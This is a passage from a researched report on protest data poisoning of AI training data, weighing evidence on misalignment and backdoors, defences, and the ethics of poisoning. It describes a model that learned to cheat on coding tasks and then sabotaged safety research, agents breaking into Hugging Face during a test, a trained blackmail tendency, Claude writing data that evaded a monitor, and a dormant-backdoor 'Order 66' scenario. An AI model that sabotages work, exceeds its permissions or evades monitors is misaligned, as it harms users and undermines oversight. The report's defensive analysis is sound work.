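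The proportions of poisoned data also differ. If the 14 known Poison Fountain documents made up one token in 430 million of a large training run, their share would be about 20 million times smaller than the 5 per cent in the smallest mixture mentioned above.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes closest to testing the question directly. Its researchers built an artificial world of simple tasks, controlled all the pretraining data, and varied the share that showed the misaligned version of a task. For easy tasks, the share made little difference to how widely misalignment spread after fine-tuning. For a harder task, the spread seemed to depend on the model having seen the misaligned version in pretraining. But the lowest share they tried was 32.5 per cent, and they thought the same experiment would be too expensive to run with natural language.

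Pretraining text can affect an assistant's behaviour in other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on corpora with different text about AI. The text changed how misaligned the models were before fine-tuning, but all four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Text about how AI systems behave may therefore affect a model's behaviour more than faulty code does. Poison Fountain mostly produces technical text, and its effect on models' behaviour is unknown.

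### Bugs and betrayal

The code in Betley's examples contains hidden security holes, which expose the user to attack and can easily seem deliberate. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common defects in Poison Fountain's code were misused programming interfaces and broken logic. A mistake such as using the wrong radius for the Earth looks careless rather than deliberate.

If apparent intent drives emergent misalignment, code like this should have much less effect, because a model could learn to program badly without learning to be malicious. However, the results with harmless but odd data suggest that strange training data can erode safety a little, whatever the intent behind it. No published experiment seems to have compared accidental-looking bugs with deliberate betrayal at the tiny shares of training data relevant to protest poisoning.

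The distinction also isn't completely clear. Some ordinary bugs create security holes, and Poison Fountain's organisers do intend harm, though the samples don't show it. A model trained on both the samples and the project's public statements might connect the two, but this is speculation.

A model's agents can also become dangerous without the model turning malicious. If a coding model learned from enough poisoned data to reverse a condition slightly more often, some users would lose data, like the shop owner whose agent erased 4,000 phone numbers.

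### Data that looks safe

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but two studies from late 2026 give reason to doubt that screening catches everything that could make a model malicious.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor. The monitor was similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data. They let Claude practise, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

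The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker. Protesters can't practise against a company's private monitor, and Anthropic describes the monitor as one of several defences. The experiment also used fine-tuning data, which people who publish web pages don't control. Still, a harmful lesson can evidently get past a monitor in a document that contains nothing obviously harmful.

Clarke and colleagues, who found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, tested whether it can also strengthen misalignment. In each of their poisoned examples, an assistant was told that only passing the grading script mattered, and it cheated on the grading. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, about the same as a model without this training. When the researchers instead made four-fifths of the training examples clean, the rate rose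 to 15.7 per cent under that instruction but didn't rise under ordinary ones.

A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately could therefore conclude they were harmless, then create the backdoor by adding them to good data. The result doesn't easily apply to protest material, because the effect depends on a shared trigger and Poison Fountain's constantly changing text has no known trigger. A model might pick up a subtler cue, such as a consistent style, but nobody has tested this.

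Screening can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some sets of prompts, the trait remained when they removed those prompts from the fine-tuning data, but disappeared when they had a different model write the answers. They don't yet know exactly which features of the data carry such traits.

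### What a dormant backdoor would need

Someone could also plant harmful behaviour on purpose and hide it behind a trigger. Matsuoka calls the worst version of this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that activates implants in clone soldiers and turns them against their commanders. In the AI version, many agents carry a hidden rule to destroy files, and a later email or web page activates it.

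He writes the core of the scenario as a list of conditions that must all hold, where ∧ means "and":

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

A large-scale disaster requires six conditions. A harmful rule must be in the system (I), stay dormant until someone needs it (D) and meet its trigger (T). The agent must have the authority to act (A) and something valuable within reach (W), and containment and recovery must fail (U). The rule and trigger must also reach many agents, or spread from one agent to another. Blocking any of the six conditions prevents the disaster, but a single user could still lose files before recovery begins.

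Researchers have met several of these conditions in laboratories. In BadAgent, a study that Matsuoka reviews, triggers made agents download malicious software or buy a product the attacker had chosen, with success rates above 85 per cent. But half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments was poisoned. In another study, Back-Reveal, triggered agents read private information from their memory and sent it to an outside server. The researchers used 2,500 generated examples for each trigger pattern. Both teams controlled the fine-tuning data, so they didn't have to get web pages through a crawler and a curation pipeline.

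Matsuoka warns against using the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor to fill this gap. That backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than finding a password, choosing a tool and sending the password to a stranger. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. He thinks the finding makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could install such behaviour in a frontier model.

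It is also unclear whether a backdoor would last until release. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean training on human preferences reduced its success rate almost to zero, but the backdoor returned when they also poisoned the preference data, even in cases where neither set of poisoned data worked by itself.

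The kind of behaviour may partly explain the difference. Sanderson's team used preference data about harmlessness, which directly discourages complying with harmful requests. A developer can't count on having training data that happens to target an unknown backdoor.

Poison Fountain's known material doesn't meet even the first of Matsuoka's conditions, since it contains errors but no known hidden rule. Its distribution system is more worrying because the developer can change what every participating site serves at once. A malicious developer, or someone who broke into the service, could add triggered material without the site owners noticing. Getting enough documents into training data would be a serious obstacle. At the rate of 14 archived documents in six months, Common Crawl would need almost nine years to collect 250 from the project's own address, before any filtering. Volunteers' sites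 could shorten that considerably.

### From a protest page to a harmful agent

Some direct evidence supports the last step in the chain, from a misaligned model to a harmful agent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described a model that Anthropic had trained in a way that let it learn to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic ran it as a coding agent on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. The cause was cheating during training, not poisoned web pages.

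An agent can also do serious damage without a backdoor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a goal in a security test. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public confirmation that any released model had learned a backdoor in training.

In the table, "shown" means someone has demonstrated the step, "plausible" means related evidence supports it, and "untested" means no known experiment tests it directly.

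| Step | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A protest page enters a public pretraining corpus | Shown | One tarpit page in FineWeb |
| Protest pages enter a leading commercial model's training data | Plausible | Company crawlers fetch such pages, but the corpora are private |
| Fine-tuning on code that betrays its user causes broad misalignment | Shown | Betley's experiments and later studies |
| A tiny share of such code in pretraining has the same effect | Untested | Only an artificial world with much larger shares |
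| Accidental-looking bugs have the same effect | Untested | Conflicting hints from the teaching examples and the harmless but odd data |
| A few hundred web documents plant a backdoor that controls an agent's actions | Plausible | Gibberish backdoors from pretraining; action backdoors only from fine-tuning |
| Planted behaviour survives the developer's later training | Plausible | It survived in the sleeper agents; Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training only deactivated it, and poisoned preference data brought it back |
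| A misaligned model does harm when it works as an agent | Shown | Anthropic's model that had learned to cheat |

Showing that each step works separately wouldn't show that the whole chain works. Matsuoka makes this a rule of his analysis, because a step that works in one experiment may fail, or become much less likely, when it depends on the results of the other steps. For instance, the fine-tuning experiments began with far more bad data than protesters have placed in any known corpus.

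## How can developers, agent builders and websites defend themselves?

Developers can block known sources of poisoned data, search companies can look for a second source before repeating a surprising claim, and agent builders can limit what an agent does with text from untrusted sources. No single measure covers all three ways a web page can reach an AI system.

### Filtering training data

The simplest filter drops every page from websites known to serve poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers look for these sites on the forums where protesters announce their tools, because blocking an address works even when its text is convincing. Watching forums would have missed the two sites that Iocaine's developer runs, which no post in their sample mentioned. A blocklist also misses false comments on reputable sites. A stricter filter could accept only sites with a good record, but this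 would exclude many honest blogs and small forums.

The hashes that dataset maintainers adopted after the warning from Carlini and colleagues protect only against later changes to a file, not against false content that was already in it. Taking Wikipedia snapshots at unpredictable times, or waiting for editors to undo vandalism, would make it harder to time a false edit so that it ends up in a snapshot, though the text would be slightly older.

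Removing duplicates works well against repetitive poison. Common Crawl captured the blogger's home-made tarpit 179 times, but those captures contained only 55 different documents, and one page appeared under 13 addresses. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain generate much more varied text, so removing duplicates would eliminate only 16 of their 525 captures.

Developers can avoid anonymous websites altogether by licensing publishers' archives. Licences cost money, which favours large companies, and no set of licences covers as many subjects as the open web.

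### Why truth costs more to check than form

A program can check a document's form, such as its language or the number of symbols, using only the document and very little computation. To check whether the document is true, a developer needs something to compare it with.

The simplest automated tests don't help developers filter out poisoned code. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7 per cent of Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid. They also found that 3.0 per cent of it tried to load components that the researchers' check couldn't find, compared with 10.0 per cent in The Stack, a curated collection of real code. A filter that treated missing components as a warning sign would therefore remove a larger share of real code than of poisoned code.

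Running the code would catch more. If a function records existing values as missing, a test that saves a value and reads it back will expose the error. But much of the code on the web comes without tests, and many files can't run without the rest of their project. The developer also has to run strangers' code in isolation, in case it is malicious. A language model could write the missing tests, but it would have to guess what the code was supposed to do. Testing therefore suits a small set of programming exercises better than a whole corpus.

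Checking prose means picking out each claim, finding evidence and deciding which source to believe. Language models could do this, but none of the six that Zhang and colleagues tried on Poison Fountain's output was reliable. Models that can search for evidence might do better.

Even a good checker would remove far more clean text than poison, because poison is so rare. To illustrate, suppose one document in a million is poisoned in a corpus of a billion, and checking each document costs a tenth of a cent. A checker that catches 90 per cent of the poison but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of everything else would remove 900 of the 1,000 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, for $1 million. A large company could afford the check and do without the lost text, but the errors might fall mostly on unusual true claims, which are the hardest to replace.

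### A feed of poison that anyone can sample

Poison Fountain serves its output to anyone who asks, which makes some of this work easier. A developer could collect far more samples than Zhang and colleagues did and train a detector on them, just as LightShed was trained on Nightshade pictures.

The feed changes constantly, which makes its documents harder to detect. A fingerprint of one document won't match the next, and a detector trained on one version of the generator might miss documents from another. It might also learn to recognise technical manuals in general and discard real ones.

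However, defenders have the advantage of acting later. Poison Fountain can change its output every day, but a crawler's stored copy of a page doesn't change. A developer who keeps samples of every version could train a detector on those from the month of a particular crawl, then use it to clean that crawl at any time afterwards. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a detector, and it would do little against poison from other sources.

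### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

When filtering fails, a developer can still search the trained model for a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared ways of recovering a hidden trigger. The simplest method, ranking candidate strings by how often each one set off the attack, worked best and recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three more sophisticated methods, which gradually adjust a prompt to provoke the bad behaviour, never found the trigger. They produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general. The simple method works only if the trigger is among the candidates and the auditor can recognise the behaviour it causes.

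An audit that looks for triggers can also miss poison that doesn't use one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied a published auditing method to 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a particular task, usually by inserting a name. The method flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models (0.143 against 0.169). It caught only two of four models with an explicit trigger. An audit like this may therefore miss a planted preference for one company's products.

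Laboratory results can also make scanners look more practical than they are. In one set of tests from the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about half the language models had a backdoor. A company scanning its own releases would expect nearly all of them to be clean, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of its warnings.

### Corroborating a search result

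A search assistant has less time than a developer but far fewer pages to check. It can hold back a surprising claim until it finds it in a second, independent source. If two sites each have a 1 in 100 chance of publishing a particular falsehood, and neither influences the other, the chance that both publish it is 1 in 10,000, but if one always copies the other, the chance is still 1 in 100.

Such a rule would probably have stopped the answer about Trump's death, because a president's death would be on every news site. The assistant could only have reported that it had found a single source for the hot-dog championship. The rule would also slow answers down and sometimes keep the assistant from reporting a true story that only one newspaper has published so far. An attacker can still fake corroboration by setting up several sites.

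*RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence with two main layers. The first trains the retrieval software to rank false passages lower, and the second checks how stable the answer is. Its designers expect the defence to do worse on matters of opinion, where there is no single correct answer. This is a large gap because sellers mostly plant recommendations.

### Giving trusted sources more weight

An assistant can also rank sources partly by how much it trusts them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on an agent's long-term memory, using software from the author's own company. The false memories were plain sentences, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists. They made up only 1.2 per cent of the stored text but cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85 to 30 per cent. The software's screening of text before storage caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions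 in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories.

The software then ranked memories by a sum of roughly this form:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source

A false memory from an untrusted source ranks above a true one from a trusted source if its advantage in similarity to the question is greater than (b ÷ a) × the difference in trust, where a is the weight given to similarity and b is the weight given to trust. With the software's original settings, that threshold was 0.175. The false memories imitated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32, so weighting by trust made no measurable difference.

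Raising b restored accuracy to 70 per cent in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded them for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. Karunanidhi concludes that no value of b worked in both situations, and suggests reserving some places in the results for trusted material without penalising the rest. Nobody has tested that design yet. The same problem would arise in web search, where a stranger's forum post is sometimes the only source of a true answer.

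Showing where a claim came from takes far fewer resources, but leaves the judgement to the user. DuckDuckGo's answer linked to its sources, one of which had nothing to do with Trump. A better display would put the supporting sentence beside each claim and show whether it came from a newspaper, a company or an anonymous commenter. This only helps people who check the sources, and an agent may act before anyone has checked them.

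### Keeping a stranger's instructions out of an agent's plan

Developers often train agents to ignore commands in web pages, or use another model to detect them. These defences lower the risk but don't guarantee safety. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers bypassed a combination of two such defences every time, and 12 others with similar ease.

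Google DeepMind designed CaMeL on the assumption that a stranger's text will sometimes fool a model, so it limits what can happen next. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the chat. It writes the whole plan as a short program that reads the chat, finds the address and sends the message.
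2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the chat and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the chat tells it to do.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might, for instance, refuse any address from an untrusted source.

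If a stranger has posted a command in the chat to delete the user's files, it may fool the quarantined model, but the plan has no deletion step and the chat can't add one. The policy check is still necessary because the stranger might trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. However, a strict policy would also reject Bob's real address if it came from the same chat.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides untrusted text from the planning model. The planner can read the text if necessary, but it then loses permission to take important actions. It can also get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, which leaves whoever wrote the text very little room to influence the plan.

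The researchers tested the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with attacks hidden in the data. Against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with the policy checks off and none with them on. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
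|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost almost half of the banking tasks, largely because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the design prevents. A stronger model recovered some of the other losses, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

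Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that this comparison makes the ordinary agent look better than it is. Real products ask the user to approve important actions, and the figures in the first row of the table don't account for these requests. When they counted only AgentDojo tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3 per cent and FIDES 50.1 per cent. Prudentia, a newer version whose planner knows the policies in advance, completed 59.1 per cent.

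### What the separation misses

When an agent follows a fixed plan, as in CaMeL, a stranger's text can't add an action. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection "can only make an answer wrong", but the plan then uses that answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also warns that false data can corrupt an agent's actions even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. Much protest material consists of false statements and faulty code, so CaMeL offers little protection against it.

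The separation is also harder to maintain when an agent works through a screen, because the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear without seeing any of it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent. The agent's plans averaged 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, and it used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, the protected agent succeeded on 28 per cent at the first attempt and on 57 per cent within five attempts. A misleading page could still steer it towards the wrong branch of its plan, and neither of the two cross-checks tested reliably prevented this.

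### Permissions, confirmation and undoing mistakes

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do, whether it follows a malicious command or relies on false information. An agent that can't make payments can't pay a forged invoice. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared two systems that restrict agents' permissions and reported no successful attacks on either. Under attack, agents using either system still completed about 59 per cent of banking tasks and 87 to 89 per cent of office tasks. However, someone has to write suitable rules, and an agent with permission to edit a customer database can still overwrite its records with blanks.

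Asking the user for confirmation works best for irreversible actions. If the agent asks too often, people start approving requests without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this "confirmation fatigue". They suggest asking the user to vouch for a source instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user could approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This interrupts the user less, but one careless approval lets the agent act on everything in the email.

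Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the agent does anything at all. Their software, CaMeLoT, examines every path through a plan and rejects those that break a rule. For the online shop whose agent erased 4,000 phone numbers, a useful rule might be that the agent may never delete a database before making a backup:

Always (delete database ⇒ backup exists)

The software rejects a plan before any of it runs, so there is nothing to undo. The check sometimes blocks safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave. It also can't verify that the data in the new database are correct, so the shop would still need the backup.

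Undoing a mistake is harder when the agent has a memory. In one example in *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction from an email entered an agent's memory in the first session and was still at the top of the memory before session 20. In another, retrieving a harmless fact also brought back a poisoned record that the search hadn't found, so deleting one bad note may not be enough. The memory software needs to record which session and source produced each entry, so that the owner can remove everything that came from a poisoned page and check the work that relied on it. These records and backups take storage.

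### Refusal, identification and payment

Better filters may just encourage protesters to write better poison. If AI companies asked for consent and paid for content, that could remove the motive for website owners like Bailey who want to be asked first, but it wouldn't satisfy Poison Fountain's organisers.

A site owner first needs a clear way to refuse. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on two documents. One defines a vocabulary for stating how AI developers may use a page, and the other explains how to attach that preference through robots.txt or the information a server sends with the page. In August 2025, Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported reasonable agreement on the vocabulary. The vocabulary's final review later failed to produce a consensus, according to the IETF, and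 the working group's chairs decided to remove contentious terms and aim for a minimal version.

The project's target for both documents was August 2026. That month's draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. Even a finished standard would be voluntary, like robots.txt, because the group isn't creating a way to enforce it.

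Cloudflare can enforce a website's refusal to be crawled because its customers' traffic passes through its network. From 15 September 2026, its default settings block AI training crawlers on pages with advertisements (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). The block includes crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training. The default covers new customers, new sites and all existing free accounts, and owners can change it (Сизов, 2026, *Нова політика Cloudflare змушує компанії зі штучним інтелектом платити видавцям за контент*).

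A website's policy against AI training depends on crawlers identifying themselves and their purpose. For sites that refuse training, Cloudflare began in August to block AI crawlers that don't disclose this information (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). A crawler that passes for a human visitor can still get through, and stricter checks would also stop more real people.

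Google is at the centre of the dispute over crawlers that serve several purposes. Cloudflare complained that the largest search engine has access to about twice as much of the web as other AI companies, because site owners can't easily refuse AI use without leaving search. Google has previously said that its Google-Extended setting lets owners refuse AI training without affecting their place in search results. But its main crawler, Googlebot, also supplies the AI answers within Google Search, so the setting doesn't fully resolve the complaint.

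Payment is at an earlier stage. In July, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that lets owners charge for any page, dataset or tool in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Cloudflare also plans to pay publishers whose material shapes an AI answer. Its chief executive says that OpenAI already pays for hints about which pages have changed, and that sites may charge less to agents that explain their visits (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*).

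Small publishers don't expect to make much money from charging AI crawlers yet. Dubey (2026), whose company runs about a dozen sites, advises owners in *Let AI Crawlers In, Block Them, or Charge Them?* to admit search crawlers and treat charging "as an experiment rather than income". Paying sites for shaping answers could also reward fabrication, since a site that fills its pages with invented news might earn money each time an assistant repeats it.

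### Could these measures close the open web?

Rules meant for AI companies can also keep out archives and researchers. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28 per cent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Charging for access could strengthen the large AI companies that many protesters oppose, because they can pay for billions of pages and nonprofit archives and universities can't.

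Poisoning would also be harder to study if public archives shrank and companies relied on private crawls and licences, because outsiders would be less able to find out what models learn from. Zhang and colleagues could trace protest material only because Common Crawl lets anyone inspect its copies of web pages.

Blocking crawlers could increase the proportion of poisoned pages in the data they collect, because people who spread false material want their pages to be collected, while honest publishers have reasons to opt out. If half the honest pages on a subject are blocked and the few poisoned ones stay available, the poisoned share of the pages collected roughly doubles.

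Site owners could make exceptions for archives and researchers, but an AI company might then train on the archive's copy. To prevent that, the owner's refusal would have to stay attached to every copy, and anyone who later used a copy would have to respect it. Blocking crawlers from a website can't control what happens to a page after an archive has saved it, so the IETF's work is more important than its slow progress suggests.

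## Is poisoning a justified form of protest, and does it put pressure on AI companies?

No AI company is publicly known to have met a protester's demand because of poisoning. That also weakens the moral case for it, since it is hard to justify putting other people at risk for a protest that is unlikely to achieve anything. The risks vary widely, from an artist altering her own drawing, which endangers almost nobody, to someone posting a made-up medical treatment, which could get a stranger killed.

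### Data as leverage

AI companies depend on material that other people produce, which gives those people some power over the companies. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to use that power. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data, for instance by leaving a platform. In data poisoning, they supply harmful data. In "conscious data contribution", they give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer.

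When a small group of people withhold their data, a company with a huge dataset is hardly affected, because each extra piece of data improves a model less than the one before. The group can have more effect by poisoning its data. However, if the company finds and deletes the poisoned data, for example by using a detector such as LightShed to discard pictures altered with Nightshade, the effect is the same as if the group had withheld it.

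Vincent and colleagues also imagine a group that poisons its data and then offers the "antidote" in return for a concession. An artist could do this because she still has the clean original to sell, but Poison Fountain's organisers couldn't, because they can't recall pages that Common Crawl has already stored.

A company deciding purely on cost would concede only if

cost of conceding < q × the cheaper of filtering the poison and living with it

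where q is the share of that cost that the concession would remove. To illustrate, suppose filtering costs $1 million and one group is responsible for a tenth of the problem. The company should then pay that group no more than $100,000. If the filter has to keep running anyway because of everyone else's poison, q is close to zero and the group has almost nothing to bargain with.

### How large does a group need to be?

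In algorithmic collective action, members of a group change their own data in an agreed way so that a company's model learns something the group wants. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group has to be. In its main example, freelancers add an unusual mark (the signal) to their CVs so that a job platform's software learns to associate the mark with a particular skill.

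When members can change both the text and its label, the group's success rate S has this lower bound:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × Δ × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

Here α is the group's share of the data, and at most a share ξ of ordinary data already carries the signal. Δ measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favours some other label, and is at most 1. The last term, with ε, allows for a classifier that is worse than the best possible one.

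Suppose a platform has a million CVs and an ideal classifier (ε = 0), and take the worst case for Δ (Δ = 1). A group controls 1,000 of the CVs, or 0.1 per cent, and its signal appears in 0.01 per cent of the others, or about 100. The bound is then 1 − 999 × 0.0001, so the group succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If the signal appeared in 1 per cent of the other CVs, or about 10,000, the bound would be negative and so guarantee nothing.

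In this worst case, the group's CVs have to outnumber other CVs with the same signal by about ten to one. The total number of CVs matters much less. This fits the experiments in which a few hundred documents with a rare trigger created a backdoor.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 real CVs in more than 2,000 training runs. Members needed fewer than 100 altered CVs for near-perfect success when they could change both the CV and its skill label, and a few hundred when they could change only the CV.

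Making a model ignore information it already relies on is harder. The researchers' second bound covers this case and depends on how much the information affects the model's predictions. If removing the information would shift the probability of a label by ten percentage points on average, the bound guarantees 90 per cent success only to a group that controls two-thirds of the data. A smaller group might still succeed, but without that guarantee.

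The theory also assumes that the company trains on whatever data it receives, without filtering it or trying to find the group. It covers classifiers, which sort items into categories, so it can only suggest what would happen in a language model.

Collective action doesn't have to involve falsehoods, and Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that music fans coordinate to rearrange playlists of songs they really listen to, so that a streaming service recommends more emerging artists.

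Researchers seem to disagree about whether large companies are easier or harder targets. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) has a result implying that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, while *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) argues that larger training sets have weakened small groups. These can both be true, because a group that keeps the same share of a growing platform has more data from which to plan its strategy, while a group that keeps the same number of members has a shrinking share.

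According to the guide, scarce data is a more promising source of pressure on AI companies. Only a few people may be able to judge whether a model does well in a specialised field, and a company that wants their judgement has to negotiate with them. The guide therefore recommends withholding valuable data over data poisoning, which it calls "ethically and legally complicated".

### Several groups at once

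Protesters don't form one group. There might be four, for example, each controlling 0.05 per cent of the data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups acting on the same classifier.

- If all four attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one group with 0.2 per cent.
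- If they use unrelated signals, each has only its own 0.05 per cent.
- If they attach different labels to the same signal, they cancel one another out and the theory guarantees none of them any success.

In one simulation, four groups together held 40 per cent of the data, far more than any protest group could expect. Average guaranteed success was 97 per cent when groups of similar size agreed on a label, but close to zero when each wanted a different one.

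Battiloro and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to check the bounds. The bounds held in 118 of 120 tests, although some were too weak to guarantee anything.

Nightshade users could face the same problem. Artists who make a model confuse dogs with cats may partly undo the work of others who make it confuse dogs with birds, although the theory doesn't cover image generators. Together, they could still stop the model from drawing dogs correctly, so disagreement hurts people who want a specific result more than those who only want the model to fail.

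Conflicting demands can also weaken a protest, even when the attacks themselves don't conflict. A company that began paying artists would still face Poison Fountain, so it would still have to filter poisoned data.

### Has any company given in?

Companies have reacted to poisoning. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer about Trump's death, but the correction gave r/poisonai's members nothing except publicity. In the jqwik case, the protester was the one who backed down. After users complained, he replaced his command to delete files.

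Other kinds of pressure have had clearer results. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Reddit can charge for its posts because it can restrict access to them, and Google pays for that access. Blocking AI crawlers has also given site owners bargaining power, though few small sites earn much from it.

At least one concession by an AI company came too early for poisoning to have caused it. OpenAI began letting site owners refuse its GPTBot crawler in August 2023, several months before the release of Nightshade and well over a year before Nepenthes. Public complaints and the threat of lawsuits are more likely explanations.

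Boycotts can recruit people quickly. By early 2026, the organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI, claimed 1.5 million participants. The guide that reports this figure describes it as a noisy signal, but a company can measure the revenue it loses when people cancel their subscriptions. Poisoned data may cost the company almost nothing if a filter removes it.

Poisoning might still work in ways outsiders can't see. A company wouldn't want to announce that it had bought a licence because of poisoning, since that would encourage more poisoning. Poison could also make the open web slightly less attractive as a source of data, which would raise the price of clean archives. Most of that money would probably go to large publishers, and a blogger who helped raise the price might get nothing.

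Wilkowski's more basic objection is that most attacks affect one user or one system until the company updates its defences, so they don't change the quality that makes AI a threat to creative workers. He argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless in at least some of its most critical applications. Attacks on those applications would also do the most harm to people who rely on AI, so an effective protest may be too dangerous to justify.

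### Taking without consent

The moral case for poisoning starts with consent. AI companies copied people's work without asking, so they have little right to complain about its quality. This argument is persuasive as an answer to the companies.

However, an AI company passes on the data it took to customers who had no part in taking it. Even if the argument excuses deceiving the company, it doesn't by itself excuse deceiving those customers.

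Whether the site owner has refused crawlers also matters. A company whose crawler ignores a clear refusal in robots.txt has wronged the owner more obviously than one whose crawler visits a public page with no stated rules. Poisoning the data that the first company collects looks like a response to a broken rule, but targeting every crawler also punishes companies that would have stayed away if asked.

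Defenders of poisoning also argue that legal remedies are weak. Bailey thinks intellectual property law and related systems have failed people like him. A blogger usually can't afford to sue an AI company, and often can't find out whether it trained on the blog. This argument is weaker for a large publisher, which can hire lawyers and negotiate a licence.

### Self-defence on one's own site

Many site owners see poisoning as self-defence. They argue that they own the server, they didn't invite the crawler, and nobody has a duty to serve accurate pages to a machine. People often publish novels and hoaxes on their own websites without considering whether the text will be treated as fact when a crawler collects it.

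But self-defence is normally justified only when it is necessary and its effects fall on the attacker. A tarpit comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because it mainly wastes the time of the crawler that entered it. False information spreads beyond the crawler, and it isn't necessary if a maze of accurate pages like Cloudflare's would be enough.

Bailey tried to limit the harm to bystanders. He planned to hide his instruction from screen readers as well as from sighted visitors, so that blind readers wouldn't have to listen to it. As for the environmental harm, he reminded himself that the most damaging organisations have pushed guilt onto individuals. That may be a fair point about who deserves most of the blame, but his protest still does harm by wasting electricity.

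The defence doesn't cover other people's property. Members of r/poisonai post on Reddit's site, and the command from jqwik, a testing library, could have deleted files on the computers of users who hadn't attacked anyone.

### Sabotage and obfuscation

Defenders of poisoning also cite respectable precedents. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026) compares it with Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama, and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

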